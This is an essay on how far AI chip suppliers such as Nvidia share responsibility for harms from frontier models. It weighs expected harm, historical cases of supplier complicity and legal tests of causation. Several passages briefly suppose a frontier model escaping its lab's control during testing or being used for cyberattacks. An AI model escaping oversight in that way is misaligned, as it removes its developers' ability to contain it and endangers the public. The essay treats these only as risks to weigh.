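- Good A does no harm in 999 uses, which is 99.9% of them. In the remaining use, it kills 10,000 people.
- Good B does no harm in 500 uses. In each of the other 500, it causes $200 of damage, roughly the cost of a scratched car door.

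The expected harm of a single use is

$$E = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each outcome and $h_i$ is the harm it does. If a life counts as $10 million, which is in the range that American regulators use, the disaster costs $100 billion. Then

$$E_A = 0.001 \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$100\text{ million}$$

$$E_B = 0.5 \times \$200 = \$100$$

Good A is a million times worse per use, even though a far larger share of its uses is harmless. The two goods would be equally bad if A's disaster happened only once in a billion uses. Pricing lives is crude, but the ranking hardly depends on the price. Even at an absurdly low $10,000 a life, A would be 1,000 times worse.

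If the other 999 uses of Good A saved 50,000 lives, it might well still be right to sell it, with great care over who bought it. The calculation shows how much precaution is justified.

The result also depends heavily on the probability of disaster, about which Huang and Amodei disagree widely. Huang puts the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at 0% (Shilov, 2026, *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*). In September 2026 he accused AI executives of stoking fears about cybersecurity to create demand for their own products (Andersen, 2026, *Jensen Huang non crede alla catastrofe*). A probability of zero would make the size of the disaster irrelevant, but zero is hard to defend. With Good A, even a one-in-a-million chance would mean $100,000 of expected harm per use. Disasters that don't end the world also count. When Patel described Chinese labs using Nvidia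 hardware to find the holes in American software first, Huang agreed that it would be "not good".

Huang's point about electricity has more force. Anyone can link almost any product to a very unlikely catastrophe, and nearly everything in a modern economy, including steel and food, "enables" weapons in some sense. A critic of chip sales therefore needs evidence that the danger is real, and some reason to think that the particular sale makes it noticeably more likely. Mythos is evidence that AI can do one dangerous thing very well. How much a sale adds to the danger depends a lot on the size of the sale.

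### One chip, a university cluster and a frontier cluster

Dangerous uses of GPUs are unlikely to be spread evenly among a billion owners. Take the training run described earlier, with every chip working at the speed assumed there. (A gaming card would be slower.)

| Buyer | Chips | Time to finish the run | What the seller usually knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 9,500 years | Almost nothing |
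| A university | 500 | 19 years | The institution, and perhaps a few of its projects |
| A frontier lab | 100,000 | 35 days | The lab, the site and the purpose |

A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article aptly compared a single GPU to a hundred-thousandth of a bomb factory rather than to a bomb, which would make a frontier cluster the whole factory.

Huang's figure counts a teenager with a gaming computer and a frontier lab as one user each, but roughly nine tenths of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centers. Much of the computing in those data centers is unrelated to frontier models. Still, Patel was surely right to tell Huang that the company was not making $60 billion a quarter from drug research and quantum computing.

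Sellers also learn more about their buyers from large orders. Huang said that Nvidia would as happily sell one graphics card as $100 billion of equipment, but every order of the larger size involves months of discussion about what the buyer is building and where. A shop that sells a single card owes the public very little beyond obeying the law. A company that sells a university 500 chips might reasonably ask who will run them and who can get access. A company that supplies a frontier cluster knows enough to ask about the danger directly, and so few buyers operate on that scale that asking would take almost no effort.

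Scale is an imperfect guide, though. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so someone who downloaded or stole a dangerous model might do serious harm with the university's cluster. More chips would still increase the danger, as Patel argued, because a million copies of a skilled hacker can do more than a thousand. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a given model. Huang told Patel that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity. If he is right, suppliers should start asking questions at a lower scale than 100,000 chips, rather than ask none at all.

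Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as chips get faster. In 2000, Japan restricted exports of Sony's PlayStation 2 because its processor might have helped to guide a missile.

### Where the weapon comparison holds, and where it breaks

Selling chips for a frontier cluster resembles selling weapons in several ways. The possible harm is grave and would fall mostly on people other than the buyer and seller. The seller knows the buyer, and a chipmaker cannot easily take the chips back. Almost none of this is true of a single GPU, so Huang is right about the GPUs he recommends to his children.

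Even the chips in a frontier cluster differ from weapons in important ways. Before they can hurt anybody, a lab has to train a dangerous model and then lose control of it or let the wrong person use it. Withholding the chips would also give up any good the model might have done, which could be enormous. A missile has a narrower set of good uses, chiefly defence and deterrence.

The comparison with weapons is most misleading about intentions. A government that exports weapons worries mainly about what the buyer wants to do with them, but a lab could lose control of a model without meaning to. An end-user certificate would be useless here, because any lab would sincerely promise not to cause a catastrophe. The supplier needs to find out whether the lab is competent, including how it tests its models, whether it can contain them, and who has the authority to stop a training run. Someone who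 ships samples of a deadly virus to a research laboratory has to ask similar questions, even when the scientists have good intentions.

Huang's favourite comparison for AI is the car, which can cause harm by accident. He told Boak (2026), in *AP Exclusive*, that people once portrayed cars as killers of children, and that society adapted by building sidewalks and crosswalks and keeping children from playing in the street. He also accepted that AI needs some regulation and safety standards. Cars are a better comparison than bombs in one way, because drivers seldom mean to hit anyone. But society learned from many separate crashes that each killed few people, and it could not learn in that way from an accident that killed millions. Governments also made manufacturers build safer cars instead of leaving safety to pedestrians.

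By September 2026, Huang was holding the labs responsible for accidents. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said labs that could not control their models should not ship them, and that he supported the use of auditors. Waiting to ship would not be enough if a model escaped during testing. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he went further in the same interview, saying that if labs insist their products can't be controlled, "we have to shut the labs down". He clearly doubted that labs had reached that point, and called the fears "not grounded on science". But if a lab ever did, it is hard to see why Nvidia should keep sending it chips until somebody else shut it down.

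## Which past suppliers were judged complicit in their customers' wrongs?

Courts have convicted sellers of an insecticide and of a chemical used in textile dyeing, but acquitted other men connected with the insecticide. Employees and protesters have condemned companies that no court tried. Several of the products were dual-use, like AI chips, so the product alone rarely decided the outcome. Comparing suppliers in nearly identical situations helps show which differences decided it.

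### Zyklon B: the same gas, different verdicts

Zyklon B was an insecticide that released prussic acid, which kills both lice and people. German forces needed large amounts of it during the Second World War because lice spread typhus. The SS, which ran the concentration camps, also used it to murder prisoners, above all at Auschwitz.

Bruno Tesch owned Tesch & Stabenow, a Hamburg firm that arranged sales of Zyklon B, hired out fumigators and taught soldiers and SS men to use the gas. In March 1946 a British military court tried him with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and his senior technician, Joachim Drosihn. Prosecutors charged them with supplying the gas knowing that the SS would use it to kill Allied nationals.

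The direct evidence that Tesch knew people were being gassed was thin. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that he had come across one of Tesch's travel reports in 1942. In it, army leaders told Tesch that burying Jews after shooting them was becoming unhygienic and that they proposed to kill them with prussic acid. Tesch suggested releasing the gas in a closed space, as fumigators did to kill vermin, and agreed to train SS men. Sehm said he made a note of this but burnt it the next day on a friend's advice. A stenographer said that in June 1942 Tesch had told her about the gassing of human beings and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied everything.

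The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, thought the real strength of the case was the prosecution's argument that a man like Tesch must have known every detail of his business. Auschwitz was the firm's second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943, and by early 1944 it was receiving nearly two tons of gas a month. Nothing in the documents or conversations directly showed that Weinbacher knew. But he ran the firm while Tesch travelled, up to 200 days a year, and he earned a commission on its profits. The court convicted both men, and the British hanged them.

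The judge advocate said that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the supply of gas to Auschwitz, no amount of knowledge could make him guilty. Drosihn testified that he had seen things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity and had told Tesch so. He denied ever instructing the SS, but he had taught courses for them, according to an exhibition text at the memorial at Neuengamme, one of the camps (Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme, 2017). The court acquitted him, and he returned to the firm as a partner. The judge advocate's rule seems right for criminal punishment, but it does not settle whether a technician who suspects that his firm's gas is being used to kill people should stay in the job.

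Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses was no war crime. After the verdict he added that the SS would have achieved their aims without Tesch. Neither argument saved his client. The second was doubtful anyway, since Tesch had sworn in a pre-trial statement, held by the British archives and published as The National Archives' *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*, that his firm had the sole right to supply Zyklon B east of the Elbe. (The gas went straight from the factory to the customer, so the SS could perhaps have done without an agent.)

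Two years later, an American tribunal at Nuremberg judged executives of IG Farben, the chemical giant. Farben owned 42.5% of Degesch, the company that sold Zyklon B, and three of the defendants sat on Degesch's board, one of them as chairman. The tribunal accepted that Degesch had supplied the gas and that the SS had used it for mass murder, but it acquitted the three on this charge. The board rarely met, its reports said little, and it left operations largely to the manager, Gerhard Peters. The tribunal also found that large shipments did not prove that anyone knew about the killing, because crowded, insanitary camps would have needed a lot of insecticide anyway.

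The prosecutors in Hamburg had treated the same kind of shipments as a sign of guilt. The Nuremberg judges had the better argument on this point. Weinbacher's lawyer had observed that killing people took much less gas than killing insects, so an order meant for murder need not have looked unusual. But the Hamburg court also had Sehm's testimony, and its defendants ran the business day to day, while Farben's directors held a stake in one that others ran. According to TU Freiberg's *The Corporation on Trial*, the Nuremberg tribunal still sentenced 13 Farben executives to between one and a half and eight years, for using forced labour or looting factories abroad.

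In the summer of 1943 an SS officer, Kurt Gerstein, swore Peters to secrecy under penalty of death and told him about the extermination programme. Gerstein wanted gas without the irritant that normally warned people of a leak, and Peters arranged it. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Germans Charged with Giving Nazis Poison Gas to Exterminate Jews Acquitted* reported that a German court sentenced Peters to five years in prison and acquitted two colleagues. Although his knowledge was more certain than Weinbacher's, another German court cleared him in 1955 because nobody had proved that the gas he sent to Gerstein had killed anyone.

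### Frans van Anraat: profit without shared purpose

In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat bought more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries. Textile firms use the chemical in dyeing, but it can also be made into mustard gas in one step. Saddam Hussein's forces used mustard gas against Iran and against Iraq's own Kurds. Nobody accused van Anraat of suggesting how to kill anyone. He admitted the sales but denied knowing that the chemical would become a weapon.

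The Court of Appeal in The Hague convicted Van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2007. Its judgment, quoted at length in the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), assumed that he had acted only for money and had no sympathy with the Iraqi regime's aims, but did not accept this as an excuse. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, he shared none of the purpose but made a very large contribution. Other suppliers had stopped by 1984, many of them under international pressure, and from 1985 Iraq's mustard gas programme depended entirely on his shipments. NJCM's *Supreme Court of The Netherlands*, a press report on the final appeal, adds that he knew by 1986 at the latest that Iraq was making the gas and would use it in the war.

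Under Dutch law, an accomplice's help need only promote the crime or make it easier, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Iraq could not have managed without van Anraat. Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* reported that the judge at his first trial had already dismissed the excuse that the attacks would have happened anyway.

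Both courts acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group. The trial court found that Iraq had committed genocide against the Kurds but, according to The Independent, concluded that all his deliveries came before the attack of March 16, 1988, when gas killed thousands of people in the town of Halabja. *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* (Van der Wilt, 2008) points out that the appeal judges acquitted him on quite different grounds. They considered a fairly low standard, whether he had knowingly accepted a reasonable chance of the crime, and decided that the evidence did not meet even that.

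The court held Van Anraat responsible because he knew that his customer was using chemical weapons in a war, but it did not assume that he also knew of a plan to destroy a people. That distinction matters for other suppliers. He received 16 years and six months in prison, after a small reduction for delays. The appeal judges said they wanted traders to know that without "increased vigilance" they could become involved in the gravest crimes.

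### IBM's German subsidiary: continuing service to a regime

Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary, kept a great deal of control over its product, whereas Van Anraat had none over his chemical once it reached Iraq. Dehomag leased out punch-card machines, which sorted and counted records mechanically, and it designed card layouts for customers, printed the cards and serviced the equipment. Its customers included the SS, the railways and the census office, which asked every household about Jewish grandparents in the 1939 census.

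The journalist Edwin Black argued in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) that IBM's headquarters in New York knew how Germany was using its punch-card machines and kept the business as long as it could. In his account, punch cards let the Nazis find, deport and exploit Jews much faster than paper files would have. He compared the Netherlands, where about three quarters of Jews died, with France, where about a quarter did. Dutch officials kept efficient punch-card records, while René Carmille, the official in charge of France's punch-card records, belonged to the Resistance and obstructed the work.

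Historians agree that Dehomag served the Nazi regime, but several who reviewed the book thought Black had claimed too much. The comparison between the two countries is weaker than it looks, because Dutch Jews also had fewer places to hide and lived under a German civil administration unusually determined to deport them. German units shot more than a million Jews in the Soviet Union without needing punch cards. Critics also found little evidence that IBM's managers in New York knew about the murders. IBM has said the Nazi authorities took control of Dehomag before and during the war.

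No court has ruled on the merits. Survivors dropped an American lawsuit in 2001 to avoid delaying payments from a German compensation fund, and in 2006 Switzerland's highest court rejected a Roma group's claim because it came too late. The case against Dehomag is fairly strong, at least for the persecution of the 1930s, because the regime's racial laws were public and Dehomag adapted its work to the customer's projects. How guilty the parent company is depends on what its executives knew and could still stop, the same test that applied to Farben's directors.

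### Dow and Polaroid: what companies did after protests

From 1965 to 1969, Dow Chemical made napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to skin as it burns, for American forces in Vietnam. Dow could not claim ignorance of the harm, because newspapers and magazines published photographs of burnt children and students blocked its recruiters on many campuses.

Dow kept selling napalm. Its leaders said that an elected government had decided how to fight the war and that the company should support it. They rejected comparisons with the German firms of the 1940s because the United States was a democracy. Greed is a hard explanation to support, since napalm brought in well under 1% of Dow's revenue and the damage to the company's reputation probably cost more than the contract was worth. In 1969 another company outbid Dow for the contract, and American aircraft continued to drop napalm.

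A doctors' group that owned a few Dow shares asked the other shareholders to vote on ending sales of napalm for use against people. The group had to go to court to press for a vote, and when shareholders voted in 1971, fewer than 3% of the votes supported the proposal. No court tried Dow for complicity over napalm, and no treaty at the time specifically banned the weapon. Many people still remember Dow as a company that should have refused to sell napalm, although refusing would have saved few Vietnamese, if any.

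Polaroid's product was much more innocent. In 1970 two of its employees in Massachusetts, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, found a sample identity card for South Africa's Department of Mines. They learned that the apartheid government was using Polaroid's instant photographs in passbooks, which black South Africans had to carry and police used to control where they lived and worked. Hunter and Williams organised protests and a boycott, and demanded that the company leave South Africa.

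Polaroid sent a group of employees to investigate. In January 1971 it announced it would stop sales to the South African government, and it pressed its local distributor to pay black workers better. It also fired Hunter. In 1977 a leaked document showed that the distributor had secretly kept selling to the government, and Polaroid ended the relationship and left the country.

Polaroid contributed far less to apartheid than Dow did to the bombing, since any photographer could have taken a passbook picture. It also met some of its critics' demands within months, which earned it a better reputation than Dow's, though Hunter and Williams deserve most of the credit. Its promise to stop selling had little effect until somebody checked the distributor's invoices.

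### Toshiba and Kongsberg: breaking the seller's own rules

Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg did wrong by selling propeller-milling machines to the Soviet Union at all, because the United States and its allies had agreed, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep such machines from the Soviet bloc. The sale did not involve an atrocity, since the Soviet Union wanted quieter submarines, as every navy does. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the machines as a simpler model, and Kongsberg supplied the computerised controls.

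An employee of a Japanese trading firm involved in the deal wrote to the committee, and the scandal broke in 1987. Barry argues that the system had always relied on executives to tell governments frankly what their products could do. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $16,000, and gave two of its employees suspended sentences. Congress went further and imposed a three-year ban on imports from the companies responsible. Some of its members had already smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The chairman and president of Toshiba's parent company resigned, although no one had shown that they knew of the sale.

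It remains unclear how much harm the machines did. Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, and Norwegian police later reported that firms in other Western countries had sold the Soviets similar equipment. Neither fact did much to calm Congress, which was angry largely about the deception.

### Cisco: alleged tailoring that no court examined

The accusation of tailoring against Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, was more detailed than any of these. In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, and began arresting and torturing its members. Thirteen Chinese nationals and one American citizen, all followers of the movement, sued Cisco in 2011 over its work on the "Golden Shield", a surveillance system.

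Justice Sonia Sotomayor set out the plaintiffs' allegations in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). They said the Chinese Communist Party invited American companies to bid on the Golden Shield because Chinese engineers lacked the skill to build it. They also alleged that Cisco's chief executive met China's president, and that the company marketed its products as useful for *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against Falun Gong. According to the plaintiffs, Cisco engineers in California then built tools that recognised patterns in Falun Gong members' internet activity and identified individual believers, and later upgraded the system. Scheffer (2026) recounts in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that one plaintiff said officers had mentioned information from the Golden Shield while beating her with an electric baton.

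Some evidence for this has appeared outside the courts. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, reports that Cisco said in a 2008 presentation that its products could identify more than 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. Cisco says it follows all relevant laws, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's investigation*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Cisco, describes the case as one about networking hardware and software that Cisco sold lawfully. If Cisco sold China the same routers it sold everyone else, it has a defence much like the one Nvidia's Huang offers for GPUs. But the routers' other uses would not excuse building a tool for finding members of a banned religion.

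The plaintiffs also said that their persecution could not have happened without Cisco. That is less certain, because an Associated Press investigation (2025) found that IBM had worked with a Chinese defence contractor to design the main Golden Shield policing system. But if only another American company could have replaced Cisco, "someone else would have done it" is a weak defence, because each of those companies could have refused for the same reasons.

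A district court dismissed the lawsuit against Cisco in 2014, and an appeals court revived most of it in 2023. The Supreme Court ended the federal claims on June 23, 2026. It held, six to three, that judges may not create new claims for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain suits in American courts. It also held, eight to one, that a 1991 law against torture does not cover those who merely assist a torturer. The judgment, *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe I, et al* (2026), returned the case to the appeals court.

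Cisco therefore won without a trial over what it knew or built. Before the Supreme Court, it did not dispute that international law holds people liable for aiding torture. Scheffer, who had signed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, thinks victims may still be able to sue companies in state and foreign courts.

### Which differences mattered

| Supplier | Knowledge | Tailoring | Essentiality | Conduct after notice | Verdict |
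|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesch and Weinbacher | Inferred from testimony and their roles | Firm trained SS men | High; sole regional agent | Kept supplying | Guilty; death sentences |
| Drosihn | Unclear | Technical work only | No shown influence on supply | Stayed at the firm | Not guilty |
| IG Farben directors | Not proven | None shown | Part-owner of the seller | No proven notice | Not guilty over the gas |
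| Peters | Certain from 1943 | Removed the warning irritant | High, but no proven link to a death | Kept supplying | Five years; cleared in 1955 |
| Van Anraat | By 1986 | None needed | Very high; only source from 1985 | Kept supplying | Guilty of war crimes complicity, not genocide |
| IBM and Dehomag | Disputed, especially in New York | High | Disputed | Kept the business | No ruling on the substance; historians divided |
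| Dow | Full | A purpose-made weapon | Low | Kept selling until outbid | No trial; lasting public blame |
| Polaroid | Clear from 1970 | Little | Low | Restricted sales, later left | No trial; milder public blame |
| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg | Knew the sale was forbidden | High | Disputed | Hid the sale | Fine and suspended sentences in Japan; US import ban |
| Cisco | Alleged | Alleged to be extensive | Disputed | Allegedly kept upgrading | Claims barred; facts untried |

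The criminal verdicts correspond most closely to what the supplier knew. Every court that convicted a supplier found that the defendant knew what the customer was doing or knew that the sale was illegal. Charges failed when prosecutors could not prove knowledge, as with the mass murder charge against Farben's directors and the genocide charge against van Anraat. But knowledge alone was not enough to convict. Prosecutors also had to prove that the defendant had some power over the supply, which they failed to do with Drosihn, and to connect the goods to the crime, which they failed to do with Peters.

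Tailoring a product to the customer matters to the verdicts mainly as evidence of knowledge, since a company can't design a system for recognising members of a religion without learning that the customer wants to find them. Van Anraat sold a standard chemical, yet he went to prison for longer than any of the Farben executives.

It is harder to tell how much it mattered whether a supplier was essential. Tesch and van Anraat both argued unsuccessfully that others would have done the same, and Dutch law did not require van Anraat's help to be indispensable. But both men dominated the supply to their customers, so their cases do not show how a small seller with many competitors would have been judged. For companies that were never tried, public opinion seems to have depended more on what they did after learning how their products were used. Dow and Polaroid were both easy to replace, but the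 public judged Polaroid more favourably because it changed its behaviour. Microsoft faced a similar choice over its services to Israel's Unit 8200.

The suppliers that courts punished had served customers that the court's own government opposed. The table omits this factor, but it may explain the outcomes as much as any listed there. British officers tried Tesch after defeating Germany. Dutch police arrested van Anraat in 2004, after Saddam had fallen, for sales he had made when several Western governments were friendlier to Iraq. Dow's customer, by contrast, was the American government. This does not make the convictions unjust, but it does make an acquittal or the lack of a trial poor evidence that a supplier behaved well.

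### How far the lessons apply to AI

All these customers intended to do what made their suppliers controversial, and most were committing known wrongs. The SS meant to kill prisoners, and South Africa published its pass laws. AI labs are instead accused of imposing a risk of harm that they hope to avoid. Van Anraat knew that Iraq was already making mustard gas and dropping it on people, whereas a chip supplier worried about loss of control has only disputed forecasts. The Dutch test of accepting a reasonable chance does allow for probabilities, but it still requires a crime that the supplier assisted.

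These cases are a better guide to deliberate misuse than to accidents. If a supplier learned that a lab was running cyberattacks for a government and kept renting it computers, the supplier's position would resemble van Anraat's. For accidents, the law on dangerous activities and careless suppliers is probably a better guide than war crimes trials.

The sample is also badly skewed. People remember suppliers when something terrible happened and somebody kept the evidence or talked about it, as Sehm did in Hamburg. Companies that refused a customer, or whose customers never got caught, left few traces. Settlements hide other cases. Scheffer notes that by 2022 victims had filed only about 300 suits under the Alien Tort Statute, of which 52 succeeded, and the Supreme Court's majority observed that many more plaintiffs had won large settlements than had won a final judgment. These ten examples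 can show which arguments persuaded judges and the public, but not how often suppliers to wrongdoers were at fault or how many guilty ones escaped notice.

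## Which suppliers are essential, and how far are they from the harm?

Some of an AI lab's suppliers dominate their markets, as Tesch and van Anraat did, while others have many competitors. People often confuse how hard a supplier is to replace with how close it is to the harm.

Essentiality is how much an outcome depends on a supplier's input, given the available substitutes. Causal distance is the number and kind of other people's decisions between the supplier's act and a harm. A company that owns the world's only mine for a metal used in detonators is essential to many bombings but distant from them. A taxi driver who knowingly takes a robber to a bank is close to the robbery but not essential to it, because any other taxi would have done.

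### Where each supplier stands

In the table's scenario, a lab rents Nvidia chips from a cloud company and releases a model, which a hacker then misuses. The last column shows the number of companies between each supplier and the hacker.

| Supplier | Substitutes | Essentiality | Companies in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | None for EUV machines | Very high | 4 (foundry, chip designer, cloud, lab) |
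| TSMC | Samsung and Intel, in part | Very high | 3 |
| Memory makers | Each other | High together, lower singly | 3 |
| Nvidia | Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium; Huawei in China | High, but lower for the biggest labs | 2 |
| Data-center builders | Many | Low singly | 2 |
| Cloud providers | Several | Moderate, but high during a training run | 1 |

The top two rows are the least controversial. Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022) counted only three companies that could make advanced chips, and only TSMC could make the most advanced ones. It said that a new plant costs around $10 billion and takes several years to build. It also put the three big memory makers' share of the market for DRAM, which is used to build high-bandwidth memory, at 93%. Losing any one of these three probably wouldn't stop frontier AI for long, but losing all of them would.

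It is harder to say whether Nvidia is essential. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google held roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 5 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit). Google's own chips, called TPUs, provided almost 4 million of those 5 million. Anthropic gets its compute mainly from Google and Amazon. So a lab can reach the frontier without relying on Nvidia.

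Huang told Patel that moving a model to other chips takes a lot of work and that models built on Nvidia's software run best on Nvidia's hardware. Patel replied that American labs already use several kinds of chip. Both are probably right, since a lab with billions of dollars can pay engineers to rewrite its software, which a university department can't afford. The customers most capable of building something dangerous can therefore replace Nvidia most easily.

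The substitutes also share Nvidia's suppliers. A lab that switches from Nvidia to Google changes its chip designer but still needs TSMC, ASML's machines and the same three memory makers. Patel cited estimates that AI chips would take 60% of the capacity of one of TSMC's most advanced processes in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If the factories are full, Google can't make many more TPUs for a lab that leaves Nvidia.

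How essential a cloud provider is depends largely on timing. According to Epoch AI, the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Epoch AI also found that the leading labs were not using much of the world's AI compute. A lab that lost its host could therefore try to outbid another customer for capacity. It would probably succeed with a year's notice, but would have no other host to move to if it were cut off in the third week of a 35-day training run. Replacing a host may get harder, because the top labs could take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years.

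Huang named plumbers and electricians as the hardest bottleneck. Nobody could build a data center without them, but we wouldn't blame the plumber who connected the cooling pipes for a cyberattack. Belonging to an essential trade evidently isn't enough to make someone responsible.

Counting the companies between a supplier and a harm is a crude measure of distance, because some companies' decisions matter more than others. A lab's decision to release a model that failed its safety tests distances ASML from the harm more than TSMC's decision to fill a routine order. A supplier's distance also depends on what it is doing. Nvidia is two companies away from the hacker when it sells racks to a cloud provider, but its engineers work directly with the lab when they speed up a model.

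Lepora and Goodin also grade contributions by frequency. ASML contributes once, when it delivers a machine, whereas a cloud company contributes every hour that it leaves the cluster running. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* quotes Elon Musk's remark about his Starlink satellite service that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off". Someone who can turn off a service like this has to keep deciding whether to supply it.

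### The "but for" test and the two fires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that English and American courts usually begin by asking whether the victim would have escaped the harm if the defendant had not acted. If the harm would have happened anyway, the defendant did not cause it. By this test, ASML helps to cause whatever a frontier model does, because no one else could have supplied the machines. Nvidia might not be a cause if the lab would otherwise have used TPUs.

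The test fails when several causes could each have caused the harm alone. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed by itself. The house would still have burned without the first fire, or without the second, so the test implies that neither fire burned it down, a conclusion courts reject.

Suppose a criminal group runs the same attack on a hospital from two clouds, and either cloud would have been enough. Each provider can truthfully say that the attack would have succeeded without its service. Under the "but for" test, then, neither provider caused the harm, and the same would be true of all ten if the group had rented from ten.

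Legal theorists have a better test, known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It works in two steps:

1. Find a set of conditions that were actually present and that together were enough to produce the harm. For the first cloud, the set contains its computers, the model, the group's instructions and the hospital's unpatched software.
2. Remove the input in question from that set. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, the input was a cause.

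Each cloud passes the test, because its set doesn't contain the other cloud. The test also gives a sensible answer when one fire destroys the house before the other arrives. The late fire is not a cause, because the house had already burned down. Likewise, if a lab trains a dangerous model on Nvidia chips while Google stands ready to supply TPUs, Nvidia's chips helped cause the result, but Google's TPUs did not.

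Some lawyers try to make the "but for" test work by describing the harm in more detail, such as an attack launched from these particular machines. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that this can make anything a cause. For example, if the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary to the injury and so passes the test.

Wright and Puppe also separate causation from whether the victim ended up worse off. The law may excuse a defendant who did cause an injury if the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway through something for which nobody was responsible, such as a flood. A rival company that would have made the same sale, knowing the same facts, seems a poor fit for this excuse. So "someone else would have sold it" is better understood as a plea for leniency than as a denial that the supplier contributed.

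The NESS test counts far too many things as causes, including the cluster's electricity and its plumbers. It also gives only a yes or a no, so it can't show that one supplier mattered more than another.

There is also no harm to trace back when a catastrophe hasn't happened yet. Some courts have in effect asked whether an act was necessary for the harm to be as likely as it was, and that test suits AI better. If a lab's new cluster raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 1.2%, the cluster accounts for the extra 0.2 percentage points, whether or not the disaster ever happens.

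### Measuring dependence with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, measures how much a joint result depends on each party. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

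Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ parties, $S$ is a group that joined before party $i$, and $v$ is what a group can achieve without the others.

Suppose a cluster needs the only lithography maker and any one of three chip designers. A group of these companies scores 1 if it can build the cluster and 0 otherwise. The four companies can join in 24 orders, and in each order one company's arrival makes the cluster possible.

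- The lithography maker joins first in 6 of the 24 orders. It can't build anything alone, so whichever designer comes next completes the cluster. Each designer does this in 2 orders.
- In the other 18 orders at least one designer is already waiting when the lithography maker arrives, so the lithography maker completes it.

The lithography maker's value is 18/24, or 3/4. Each designer's is 2/24, or 1/12, and the four values add up to 1.

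The result depends on the market. If chips are so scarce that the cluster needs the output of two designers, the lithography maker's share falls to 1/2 and each designer's doubles to 1/6, so a shortage makes replaceable suppliers more essential. The result also depends on which companies are listed. If the cluster again needs only one designer but a sole foundry is added to the list, the lithography maker and the foundry get 9/20 each and each designer gets 1/30. The lithography maker is as indispensable as before, but its share is lower because the foundry is indispensable too.

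These numbers don't measure blame, because the formula doesn't include what anyone knew or wanted. Suppose the lithography maker sold its machine six years ago to a respectable foundry, while one of the designers has an email in which the lab describes its plan to attack a power grid. Their values would still be 3/4 and 1/12, but most people would blame the designer and hardly think about the lithography maker. In AI, too, the most essential suppliers tend to be the most remote, and they usually know the least about how anyone will use the chips.

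The Shapley value is more useful for deciding where a restriction would have the most effect. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, which is a large part of why Chinese factories have lagged behind TSMC.

### Would refusing change anything?

Christensen uses the term "inconsequence argument" for the claim that others would sell anyway. He quotes Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, who in 2014 called the Hong Kong police's use of British-made tear gas "a rather immaterial point" because they could have bought tear gas from the United States.

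Christensen distinguishes a seller who says afterwards that a sale made no difference from one who says beforehand that it won't. Suppose the evidence suggests that no rival can match an order, the seller goes ahead, and it later turns out that a rival could have. The seller was lucky but still acted wrongly, given what it knew. He also thinks there is something wrong with a seller who never looked at the evidence, even if it would have supported the sale. A chip supplier that argues its sales make no difference should therefore be able to show what it checked before it shipped.

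Huang's version concerns China, which he thinks already has enough compute for a model like Mythos. He told Patel that Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, because energy there was abundant, and that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. Patel answered that Huawei's 910C had only a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's H200.

Even on Patel's figures, Huang has a reasonable argument. A training run that needs 100,000 H200s would need 200,000 to 300,000 Huawei chips, plus much more electricity and engineering. A country that makes millions of chips could manage that for one important project, so refusing to sell H200s might well not stop China from training one model of that size.

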